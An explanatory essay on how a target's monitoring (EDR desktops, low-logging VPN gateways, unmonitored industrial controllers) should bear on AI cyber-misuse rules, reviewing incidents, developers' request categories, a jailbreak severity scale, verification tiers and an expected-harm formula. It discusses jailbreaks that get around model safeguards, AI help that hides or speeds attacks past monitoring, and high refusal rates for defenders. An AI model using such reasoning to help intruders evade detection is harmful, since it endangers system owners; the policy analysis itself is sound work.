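# How the Monitoring of a Target System Should Affect Judgments of AI Misuse Risk

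## Techniques, targets and monitoring

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI model to cause harm on purpose. In computer security, it arises whenever someone asks a model for help with a hacking technique, and developers write rules on which of these requests their models should answer. The target is a less obvious consideration for these rules than the technique or the person asking, but it matters because computers, network equipment and factory machinery differ greatly in how closely people monitor them, and an attack noticed early may do little damage.

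### One technique, three targets

Persistence is security specialists' term for techniques that keep hidden access to a system after a break-in. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, defines persistence on industrial systems as the techniques that preserve an intruder's access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". MITRE D3FEND's *Persistence*, an entry in a sister catalogue, defines it for office IT in almost the same words. An AI model might receive three requests for help with persistence that are identical except for the target.

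- One request concerns an office desktop. The desktop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do, raises alerts and can block them. The records that a system produces about its own activity are its telemetry, and this desktop sends a steady supply to a security team.
- Another concerns a VPN gateway, through which employees at home reach the company's internal network. The gateway is a network appliance, i.e. a dedicated device such as a firewall, router or VPN gateway. Because it faces the internet, it is also an edge device. It records little.
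- The remaining request concerns an industrial controller, a device that runs or supervises physical equipment, in this case a pump at a waterworks. Controllers are part of operational technology (OT), the controllers, networks and computers that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. Nobody watches this controller.

Does the difference in monitoring justify different answers?

There is a straightforward case that a target's monitoring should affect judgments of misuse risk. If an intruder tries to keep access to a monitored desktop, the security team may notice and remove them before they do any damage. When an AI helps someone keep access to an unmonitored pump controller, that safeguard is missing. MITRE's definition of persistence also covers only whether access survives. How well the access stays hidden depends heavily on the target, and on an unmonitored device hiding it takes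 almost no effort.

The case against treating poor monitoring as a reason to refuse is less tidy than the case for it, but it isn't weak. EDR protects a desktop only if somebody responds to its alerts, and sometimes nobody does. The owners of gateways and controllers have the fewest tools for finding intruders, so they may benefit most from a model that will explain how intruders keep their access. Refusing because of poor monitoring could therefore harm these owners most.

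### Three tests of monitoring maturity

Before anyone can weigh these arguments, "monitored" needs a more exact meaning. Monitoring maturity is the extent to which a system passes three tests:

1. Does anything record the activity?
2. Does anyone recognise it as hostile?
3. Does anyone act in time, i.e. before the attack does its harm?

The tests follow how incident responders already divide their work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Analysts often have to investigate further to decide whether a harmful event is a security incident. Responding to the incident is another separate function, with its own staff,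 plans and delays.

A system can record an attack without anyone recognizing it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) described such a case in an advisory on an intrusion at a large federal agency. Intruders entered a public-facing server on 11 July 2024. Four days later, the agency's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software detected one of their tools on that server and raised an alert. The agency could have used it to stop the intrusion in its first week, but nobody saw it. The intruders went on to reach other machines, and the security team learned of them only on 31 July, when alerts from a different server prompted an investigation.

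In a British case, the outsourcing company Capita detected an attack but did not act in time. On 22 March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, the security system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automatic measures. Capita's target was to respond within one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device, and by then the attacker had got further into the network. About a week after the download, the attacker copied nearly a terabyte of data and then deployed ransomware. The regulator found that Capita's security operations centre was understaffed and had been missing its response targets for at least six months.

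The line between the second and third tests is not perfectly sharp. Software flagged something at both the federal agency and Capita. The cases differ because the agency's staff never saw the alert, whereas Capita's alert had a high priority and a deadline, which the company missed by more than two days. EDR can also block a program automatically, which meets both tests without human involvement. The Capita case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this, since the automatic measures there did not stop the attack.

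Poor planning and slow procedures can delay a response, as a shortage of staff can. The federal agency had not tested its response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. When CISA arrived, the agency could not give it remote access to the central log system, and a change control board had to approve installing CISA's own EDR software. By then the agency had contained the intrusion, so the delay affected the investigation more than the attack. In a faster attack, it might have mattered a good deal.

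A system that fails the first test usually fails the others as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: Observability and Threat Hunting Must Improve* quotes a blog post by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): "you can't hunt what you can't see". Industrial sites are a partial exception, because people there can see the machinery. *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), from the industrial security company Dragos, describes investigations that began because someone on site felt something was wrong with operations. In many of them, nobody had collected the telemetry needed to establish whether an attacker was involved. A person who notices a pump behaving strangely may still prevent the worst damage, but by then the process has already begun to go wrong.

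Because of the words "in time", the result of the third test depends on the attack. A team that reliably responds within a day would probably stop an intruder who needs a week to find and copy a database, but would be too late to stop one who needs ten minutes to switch off a pump. A rating of monitoring maturity therefore can't be based on the device alone, and has to assume something about what the attacker wants to do and how quickly.

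### Why EDR seldom runs on appliances and controllers

EDR is a program that the owner installs on the computer to be monitored. The computer needs an operating system that can run other companies' software, and enough spare memory and processing power to run EDR continuously. Desktops have both. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that organisations specify office systems with enough resources to support additions such as security software. If EDR causes a problem, someone can restart the computer with little loss.

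An appliance's manufacturer typically chooses its operating system and often keeps the customer out of it. Broadcom's *Can I install third party software on EDR appliance?* explains that on one such product, the customer's administrator can neither change the operating system nor install third-party software. That product is itself a security device, so the restriction hardly reflects indifference to security. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review of break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant consultancy, observes that these devices have minimal storage and cannot support traditional security tools, which leaves investigators with few traces to examine. Sophos' *Pacific Rim learning to eat soup with a knife*, an appliance maker's account of its own experience, adds that people overlook these devices because they think of them as invisible and only carrying other machines'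 traffic.

The owner of an appliance therefore depends on whatever records the manufacturer builds in. The NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, written with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, recommends that manufacturers record logins, configuration changes, software updates and the starting of programs, and support sending these logs to another machine in near real time. The NCSC calls the wider goal "forensic observability", meaning that the owner should be able to find out what happened on a device and whether to trust it again. NI Cyber Security Centre's *Forensic Observability* likewise advises small businesses and charities to buy equipment with detailed logs and built-in tools for investigation. Some VPN gateways keep good records without EDR, so knowing that a target is a VPN gateway gives reason to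 expect poor monitoring but does not establish it.

Security software is harder to run on controllers. Manufacturers design them for one industrial process, and NIST warns that they may lack the memory and computing power for any added security function. Many must respond within strict time limits, so a program that causes even a small delay could disturb the process. Operators cannot restart them at will, and often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Some vendors' licence and service agreements forbid third-party security products, and an owner who installs one can lose support. Controllers also stay in service for a decade or more, by which time the vendor may have stopped updating them. Anti-malware software may not exist for some types of controller.

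NIST suggests putting the protection elsewhere, for example in a firewall that inspects traffic on its way to the controller. An operator can also monitor the industrial network from outside the controller, although Dragos estimates that few operators do so meaningfully. The recognition test is difficult even with good records, because an intruder collecting configuration data from an engineering system may look much like an engineer doing the same. OT also includes standard computers with standard operating systems, which many plants use to run their control software, and some of these could run EDR if the vendor agreed.

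### Uplift, dual use and dwell time

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI help beyond the baseline of what they could do without it. If someone would have kept access to the gateway anyway, by the same means and for as long, the model's help produced no uplift, however bad the outcome. On the baseline, Kutscher judges that attackers were already using AI in 2025, but that most successful intrusions that year still came from basic human and organisational failures. This judgement covers one year in a fast-moving field, and it concerns breaches in general rather than any one kind of target.

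Monitoring affects an attack once it is under way, while uplift depends on what the attacker lacked, but the two may still be correlated. According to NIST, industrial operating systems and control networks require different skills from office IT. An ordinary intruder probably has fewer of these industrial skills, so a capable model could help more with attacking a controller than with attacking a desktop. This inference would not hold for an attacker who already employs control engineers.

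Dual use means useful to both attackers and defenders. Persistence is an example, since a security tester may imitate it to find out whether the owner's staff notice, and an investigator has to know where an intruder could have set it up. Monitoring features can be another. The NCSC cautioned in 2025 that a function for collecting the contents of a device's memory might help a malicious actor as much as a defender. In July 2026, however, one of its technical directors listed "observability helps attackers" among the myths that hold manufacturers back, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*. The two positions are compatible, because the 2025 guidance asked manufacturers to build the function securely, and the director was discussing well-designed features that check who is using them.

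The same official said that where an appliance lacks built-in records, defenders often still have to use reverse engineering or specialist vulnerability research to investigate a compromise. Poor monitoring therefore pushes defenders towards work that looks like an attack. Someone who asks an AI model how to get inside a closed gateway could be an intruder, or could be the owner's investigator trying to learn whether an intruder is already there. On a desktop with EDR, the investigator would more often read the telemetry instead.

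Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its detection. It was about three weeks at the federal agency. The measure is convenient, but it covers only the first two tests. Capita's dwell time, counted to the first alert, was ten minutes, and the attacker still stole the data of millions of people. Dwell time also leaves out undetected intrusions, which is a serious gap for devices that record little. Kutscher reports that some intruders stay far longer than organisations usually keep their logs, so when investigators do find an old intrusion, the logs from its beginning may be gone.

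### Hardness, exposure and consequence

People often confuse monitoring with three other properties of a target. Hardness is how difficult the system is to enter. Exposure is how much of it an outsider can reach from the internet. Consequence is how much harm follows if it fails or the wrong people gain control of it.

The federal agency's intrusion shows how hardness and exposure differ from monitoring. The agency's servers lacked hardness. The intruders used a flaw that had been public for 11 days, and two weeks later they used it again on another server that the agency had still not patched. Both servers were exposed because they faced the internet. The unread alert was a monitoring failure, but reading it would not have made either server harder to enter. Nelson and colleagues make the same distinction by placing safeguards under the function "Protect" and the discovery of attacks under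 "Detect". Hardness can also change while monitoring stays the same. Once a manufacturer stops issuing security updates for a gateway, each newly discovered flaw stays open, but the logs are unaffected.

CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) describes edge devices as technology on the boundary of an organisation's network that outsiders can reach from the public internet. A gateway has to be reachable to do its job, whether or not anyone reads its logs. The waterworks controller may sit behind several other networks, unmonitored and not directly exposed, but attackers can still reach it. Dragos finds that most OT incidents begin in the systems that connect the office to the plant, such as remote access equipment, so an attacker may have to pass through better-monitored machines first. Whether those machines raise an alarm can matter more than anything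 on the controller itself.

The harm an attack could cause is the property most easily confused with the level of monitoring, because serious potential harm and weak monitoring often occur together in OT. NIST lists injury, death, environmental damage and lost production among the possible results of an OT failure, while the main concern for office systems is the confidentiality and integrity of data. But OT also includes building automation, and an unmonitored controller might only run the ventilation in a storeroom. Capita's systems, by contrast, raised an alert almost at once but held pension records, in some cases with details of criminal convictions.

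The desktop, the gateway and the pump controller differ in all four respects, so a reader who feels that the pump calls for a more cautious answer may be reacting to the water supply rather than to the missing telemetry. A cleaner comparison would use two identical controllers on identical pumps, equally hard to break into and equally isolated from the internet. Only one would be on a network with a staffed monitoring system, so only monitoring could justify a model answering differently about the two.

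## What AI developers' rules say about the target

The published cybersecurity rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not distinguish between those two controllers. The rules work at three levels: request rules determine what a model will answer, access programmes determine who may get fuller answers, and capability thresholds determine how strong a model must be before the developer adds safeguards. Rules at all three levels refer to the target, usually because of the damage an attack on it could do or the difficulty of breaking into it, but they hardly ever mention how well it is monitored.

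### Anthropic's four categories of request

When Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published a post describing the model's safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous uses and block them. In the post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

- Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware development, theft of data, evasion of security software and sabotage of physical processes. Anthropic's reason is an asymmetry, because these actions offer far more to attackers than to defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, but aims to block them all because they can do great harm and often occur in real attacks.
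- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (trying to break into a system in order to test it), moving from one machine to others, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and persistence. Security professionals do this work every day, and it is risky precisely because it imitates an attack. For Anthropic, the difference between legitimate and harmful cases lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
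- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Here use tends towards defence, and Anthropic expects to allow many requests. It still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin", so that fewer high-risk requests slip through.
- Benign use includes secure coding, installing patches, setting up EDR, analysing logs and responding to incidents. This work improves security with almost no scope for abuse, so Anthropic regards any block as a probable false positive.

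Most entries name a technique. Persistence is high-risk on any device, so one entry covers the desktop, the gateway and the pump controller. Three high-risk entries also name a target: security assessments of industrial control systems, of telecom core networks, and of financial infrastructure such as payment and settlement systems. Penetration testing is already high-risk, so these entries probably matter most for less intrusive assessments that might count as low-risk on an office network. Two prohibited entries also depend partly on the target: sabotage of physical processes such as power and water, and attacks on the internet's backbone.

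A failure in any target on this list could affect a great many people. The list has no separate entry for firewalls and VPN gateways, although they often record little activity, and it treats a well-monitored power station the same as an unmonitored one.

Monitoring affects the categories indirectly, through the ban on helping users evade security software or tamper with logs. An intruder may need that help to stay on a desktop with EDR but may not need it on a gateway that records little, so a request targeting the better-monitored machine could fall into the stricter category. The ban is still justified because help with evasion would weaken monitoring wherever it exists, but it doesn't protect devices that have no monitoring to evade.

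Defenders of those devices may also fare worse under the categories. Log analysis falls in the benign category, but on an appliance without useful logs, investigators may need the vulnerability research that the NCSC's technical director described. Anthropic classes vulnerability research as high-risk when it searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. A manufacturer's poor logging could therefore move an investigator's work from the most permissive category to one that Anthropic aims to block.

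### The draft severity scale

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. In the same post, Anthropic proposes a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

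Capability gain measures how much a successful jailbreak helps attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still needs expertise. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes.

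Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization depends on the effort and skill needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, since hacking expertise counts under capability gain. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

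None of these axes measures how well the target systems are monitored. Breadth is the number of targets, regardless of their defences. Ease of weaponization covers only the steps up to a working attack, before a security team could notice it. Leaving monitoring out makes sense because a jailbreak opens up the model to everyone who learns it, and Anthropic can't know in advance what they will attack. Assessors may raise the final level above the sum if they think the scores understate the real risk, as they presumably could for a jailbreak that mainly helps against unmonitored controllers. They are not allowed to lower it, so good monitoring could never reduce a rating.

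Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability from December 2021. Two of the cases take place that month and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The jailbreak gives attackers something new, so its level is higher. In the other case, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

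Anthropic therefore already accepts that facts outside the model can change the rating that the same model behaviour deserves. A target's monitoring is another such fact, although it affects whether an attack succeeds rather than the baseline.

### Verifying the user

A classifier can rarely determine from the text of a request who is asking and with whose permission. Anthropic addresses this by checking users beforehand. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated on 6 October, describes a scheme that gives verified security professionals access to recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. The scheme previously had one level of access and now has three.

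| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Professional standing or an established security programme, background checks, stricter account security |
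| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of necessary work that Red Team Access does not allow |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. It also has to show that its testers are competent and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm can qualify with a single proof of standing, such as an accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic has to approve work for clients separately.

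Some of this work, such as developing offensive tools, seems to overlap with what Fable 5's classifiers should block for everyone. The much shorter list of things that remain forbidden in every tier includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. These are mostly harmful outcomes, so Anthropic judges verified users less by their technique and more by what they are trying to bring about.

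The target matters again in the top tier, Specialized Access, which Anthropic reserves for teams that must run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators. The waterworks could therefore get help investigating an intrusion, but would need a higher tier for a full penetration test of its pump controller.

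In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic gave several reasons it might turn an organisation down, all of which concern the user and the user's surroundings. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is, or the organisation's main business may not be defensive. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

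Authorisation can partly substitute for monitoring. If the owner has approved a test, somebody responsible for the system knows about it and can stop it, even if the device records nothing. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. As long as an attacker keeps using the model, Anthropic can notice an attack on an unmonitored gateway as readily as one on a desktop, although it can see only the requests and not what happens on the device.

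OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak. Everyone starts with standard safeguards. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for verified defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply for Red. Individuals who want Blue must verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The most capable general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, so stronger models require stronger verification. Users in every tier may work only on systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't define any tier by the kind of target.

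### Capability thresholds and hardened targets

The rules so far concern individual requests and users, but developers also publish frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, and both refer to defended targets. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal.

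At the High threshold, OpenAI worries that automation will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical threshold, it worries that a single actor might cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The whole framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before a High model is released, and requires them during development too for a Critical model.

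OpenAI has already applied the Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, but the September decision still used the 2025 wording.

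Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single cyber threshold, which doesn't mention the target's defences. A model reaches it if it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Estimates of expected harm could take monitoring into account, since an attack stopped early does less damage, but Google DeepMind doesn't state this. It lists user verification as one possible safeguard for models that reach the threshold, but doesn't set out access tiers.

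Other developers' thresholds also vary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared six companies' wording as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

| Developer | Wording about the target's defences |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "reasonably hardened targets" (High), "hardened targets" (Critical) |
| Microsoft | "hardened targets" (Critical) |
| Meta | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" |
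| Anthropic | Nothing on hardness, but mentions "hard-to-detect network intrusions" |
| Amazon | None |
| Google DeepMind | None |

Even where companies mention defences, they mostly seem to mean how hard the target is to break into. Meta's examples of best practice are installing all patches and requiring more than a password to log in, neither of which alerts the owner to a break-in. Astra's tests measured how well software resisted attack, and OpenAI describes no security team trying to detect the model as it attacked. Anthropic's wording comes closest to covering monitoring, but it treats how hard an intrusion is to detect as a feature of the intrusion, although this also depends on the target.

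The Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on what counts as "best practice" or "state of the art" security. This makes the thresholds hard to compare, because two companies could both say they tested a model against a "hardened" network and mean different things by the word. The Forum also notes that simulated test networks may have no defenders, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a network with a security team.

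### Why defended targets appear to count both ways

Developers treat a model's success against a well-defended target as a danger sign, while the argument from monitoring implies that a request about a poorly defended target is more worrying. These views are compatible because a capability threshold concerns how much a model can do, whereas a judgment on a request depends on how much harm is likely to follow from answering it.

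A model that can break into a hardened operating system can probably also break into an old, unpatched server. But a model's failure against the operating system is weak evidence that it couldn't help someone attack the server. A model below OpenAI's High threshold may therefore still be dangerous to owners with weak defences.

Developers could reasonably reply that easy targets don't belong in a threshold for severe harm. If almost anyone can already break into a system, a model's help adds little. OpenAI requires the harms it tracks to be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve them in the same way with existing tools. It suggests using the tools of 2021 as the baseline. A model can also meet OpenAI's High threshold through the alternative based on exploiting vulnerabilities, which doesn't require a hardened target.

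The reply is weaker for industrial controllers, because an ordinary intruder may lack the skills to attack even a poorly protected one. A model that supplied those skills could provide a lot of uplift without defeating a hardened system.

A single target can also raise both concerns. If a model found an unknown flaw in a fully patched VPN gateway that records little, that would be evidence that the model is capable, and the owner would probably struggle to notice the break-in that followed.

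### Technique, target or verified user

Rules based on technique have a large practical advantage because the technique is usually visible in the request. A classifier can apply the same rule to millions of people without knowing who they are or which machine they have in mind. But these rules also restrict defenders who use the same techniques. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models. The rules also have to work against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to catch it.

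Unlike a rule based on technique, a rule based on the target can account for the same action being a nuisance on one system and a disaster on another. It suits power grids and payment networks, where the harm could be extreme and relatively few people have a legitimate reason to run attacks. But it is much easier to evade than a rule based on technique, because a user can leave out the target or lie about it, and code written for a test machine may work equally well on a real one. It can also deny help to the owners of the equipment it is supposed to protect.

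A rule about monitoring would also be hard to apply, because a request may show that the target is a VPN gateway but rarely shows whether the gateway sends its logs anywhere or whether anybody reads them. The developer would have to rely on what is typical for that class of device, or on the user's word.

Verification is the most direct way to check who is doing high-risk work and with what authority, which Anthropic considers the decisive question. It lets a developer help a professional tester without giving everyone the same help. But it is slow and selective. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though in October Red Team Access decisions were taking longer because of high demand. Independent testers can't apply for the higher tiers at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre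 of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. An approved user may also be dishonest or lose control of an account, which is presumably why both companies require strict account security.

For high-risk dual-use work, the case for verification is the strongest of the three, because an authorised tester and an intruder can use the same technique on the same target. Verification still needs the other two approaches, because someone has to decide which techniques require it, and Anthropic's top tier depends on the target. OpenAI also combines approaches for users it hasn't verified, by making Astra refuse more techniques when an account looks risky.

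Information about monitoring would be most useful for high-risk requests from people the developer hasn't verified. A verified tester should already have the owner's permission, and prohibited requests from ordinary users are refused however good the monitoring is. Anthropic currently aims to block unverified high-risk requests on Fable 5 too, so poor monitoring can't make the response any stricter. Poor monitoring could be a reason to keep the block only if Anthropic later relaxed it for better-monitored targets.

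## Calculating how monitoring changes the expected harm

A developer thinking of relaxing a block for better-monitored targets would need to know how much the monitoring changes the expected harm. A short calculation gives a rough estimate. It also shows that the effect depends on the kind of help the AI gives, and that for some kinds, poor monitoring is a reason to worry less.

### The formula

The extra harm from AI help is the number of attempts, multiplied by the change in the share of attempts that succeed unstopped, multiplied by the harm per success. An attempt succeeds unstopped if the attacker gets far enough to do harm and the defenders don't halt the attack first. In symbols:

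extra harm = N × [p₁(1 − s₁) − p₀(1 − s₀)] × H

- N is the number of attempts.
- p is the share of attempts that reach the point of harm, meaning that the attacker will do damage unless someone intervenes.
- s is the stop probability, the chance that defenders notice the attack and halt it before it does its harm.
- H is the average harm per success.
- The subscript 0 means without AI help, and 1 means with it.

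The stop probability is the chance that defenders notice the attack multiplied by the chance that they then act in time. The first two tests of monitoring maturity cover noticing, and the third covers acting in time. An attack gets through if defenders fail at either stage. The US federal agency failed to notice, and Capita failed to act in time.

Risk analysts already divide the problem similarly. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR CAM) Standard V1.0* (2025), a standard for measuring how much security measures reduce losses, splits detection into visibility, monitoring and recognition, and treats response separately. According to *FAIR-CAM*, the institute's introduction to the standard, security measures can change both how often losses happen and how large they are. The formula above is cruder because it counts an attack as either stopped or not. It therefore leaves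 out partial reductions in harm, such as when a security team interrupts a thief halfway through copying a database.

The formula also leaves out the benefit to defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by five properties. Two estimate potential harm, two estimate the benefit to defenders, and the fifth, technical complexity, affects both. A high result from the formula is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether to refuse.

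### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Attackers make 1,000 attempts on desktops and 1,000 on network appliances, which differ here only in how they are monitored. On both, 10% of attempts reach the point of harm without AI and 20% with AI.

| | Desktops | Appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that defenders notice | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that they act in time once they notice | 75% | 50% |
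| Stop probability | 60% | 10% |
| Successes without AI | 40 | 90 |
| Successes with AI | 80 | 180 |
| Successes that AI help adds | 40 | 90 |

The AI's help brings another 100 attempts to the point of harm in both columns. Defenders halt 60 of those on desktops but only 10 on appliances, so the same help adds 40 successes on desktops and 90 on appliances, or 2.25 times as many.

That ratio comes entirely from the shares that get past the defenders, 90% and 40%. It would be the same whether AI help raised the share reaching the point of harm to 11% or to 50%. The ratio depends much more on how well the desktops are monitored than on how poorly the appliances are. If nobody monitored the appliances, it would rise only from 2.25 to 2.5, but if the desktops' stop probability were 95% instead of 60%, it would rise to 18. The case for treating the two targets differently is strong if desktop monitoring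 is excellent and fairly modest if it is mediocre, so real coverage figures matter.

### Targets that are already easy to attack

The example assumes that attackers without AI do equally well on both targets before defenders intervene. Suppose instead that 18% of unaided attempts on appliances reach the point of harm, and that AI still raises this to 20%. Successes on appliances then rise from 162 to 180, so AI adds 18, fewer than the 40 it adds on desktops. With these stop probabilities, the order of the two targets reverses once more than about 15.6% of unaided attempts on appliances reach the point of harm.

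The appliances are still the more dangerous place for an attack, with 180 successes against 80. But attackers would have achieved most of those successes without help, so the uplift is small. Help with persistence on a device that records little may also provide little uplift, because hiding there is easy. An unmonitored intruder can also keep trying until something works, which would further raise the share of successes achieved without help.

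Estimates for a real kind of attack, ransomware, show a similar ceiling. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. They estimated that, without AI, such a group has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of moving to other machines and 80% of causing the final damage. Multiplying these gives about 11%, close to the roughly 10% they use for the whole attack.

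An attack step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, however good the AI is, and one that succeeds half the time can at most double. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted, both human and simulated, often gave this kind of reason for expecting modest uplift. But the success rate of the whole attack can rise by a much larger factor, because small gains at several steps multiply.

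Attacking industrial controllers takes rarer skills, so the unaided share may be near zero, and almost every success with AI would then be an additional one. In that case, weak monitoring makes the result worse, as in the original example.

### Help that hides or speeds up an attack

So far, the AI has helped attackers get further but has not changed the defenders' chances of catching them. Some help instead makes the attacker's activity less noticeable, without bringing more attempts to the point of harm.

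Suppose 100 attempts on each target reach the point of harm, and AI help halves the probability that monitoring stops an attempt. On desktops, that probability falls from 60% to 30%, so expected successes rise from 40 to 70. On appliances, it falls from 10% to 5%, so expected successes rise from 90 to 95. The help adds 30 successes on the well-monitored desktops and 5 on the poorly monitored appliances, because monitoring on the appliances stopped few attempts even without it.

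*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, makes the same distinction. Its equations have one term for AI that makes break-ins more likely whatever the defender does, and another for AI that erodes defences the defender has paid for. In the model, each further investment in defence gives attackers more reason to invest in AI, since there is more defence to erode. However, each further investment in erosion has less effect than the one before.

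The formula above separates into the same two parts:

extra successes = N(p₁ − p₀)(1 − s₀) + N × p₁(s₀ − s₁)

The first part counts the attempts that get further because of AI and that existing monitoring would have missed. It is larger where monitoring is weak. The second part counts the attacks that defenders would have stopped if AI had not reduced their chances, and it tends to be larger where monitoring is strong. Suppose AI help doubles the share of attempts reaching the point of harm, from 10% to 20%, and halves the probability that defenders stop them. Then 1,000 attempts on desktops yield 100 extra successes, and so do 1,000 attempts on appliances. The difference in monitoring cancels out only because of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that it is not safe to assume in general that poorly monitored targets are riskier.

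AI can reduce the stop probability without helping an attacker hide. If it lets an attacker work so quickly that desktop defenders act in time only half as often, the stop probability also falls from 60% to 30%. Murray and colleagues recorded an argument from their human experts that speed could help an attacker through steps with a high risk of detection, though it would matter less against automated defences. A rule that singles out requests about evading security software would miss this effect, because a request to automate a tedious task doesn't mention security software.

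### When a success does more harm

Now suppose that each success on an industrial controller does ten times the harm of a success on a desktop or an appliance, and that the controllers are monitored as well as the desktops, with a stop probability of 60%. Help that raises the share of attempts reaching the point of harm from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier example, then adds 40 successes on the controllers, or 400 units of harm. The same help adds 90 successes on the appliances, or 90 units, so the controllers are a much greater concern despite their good monitoring.

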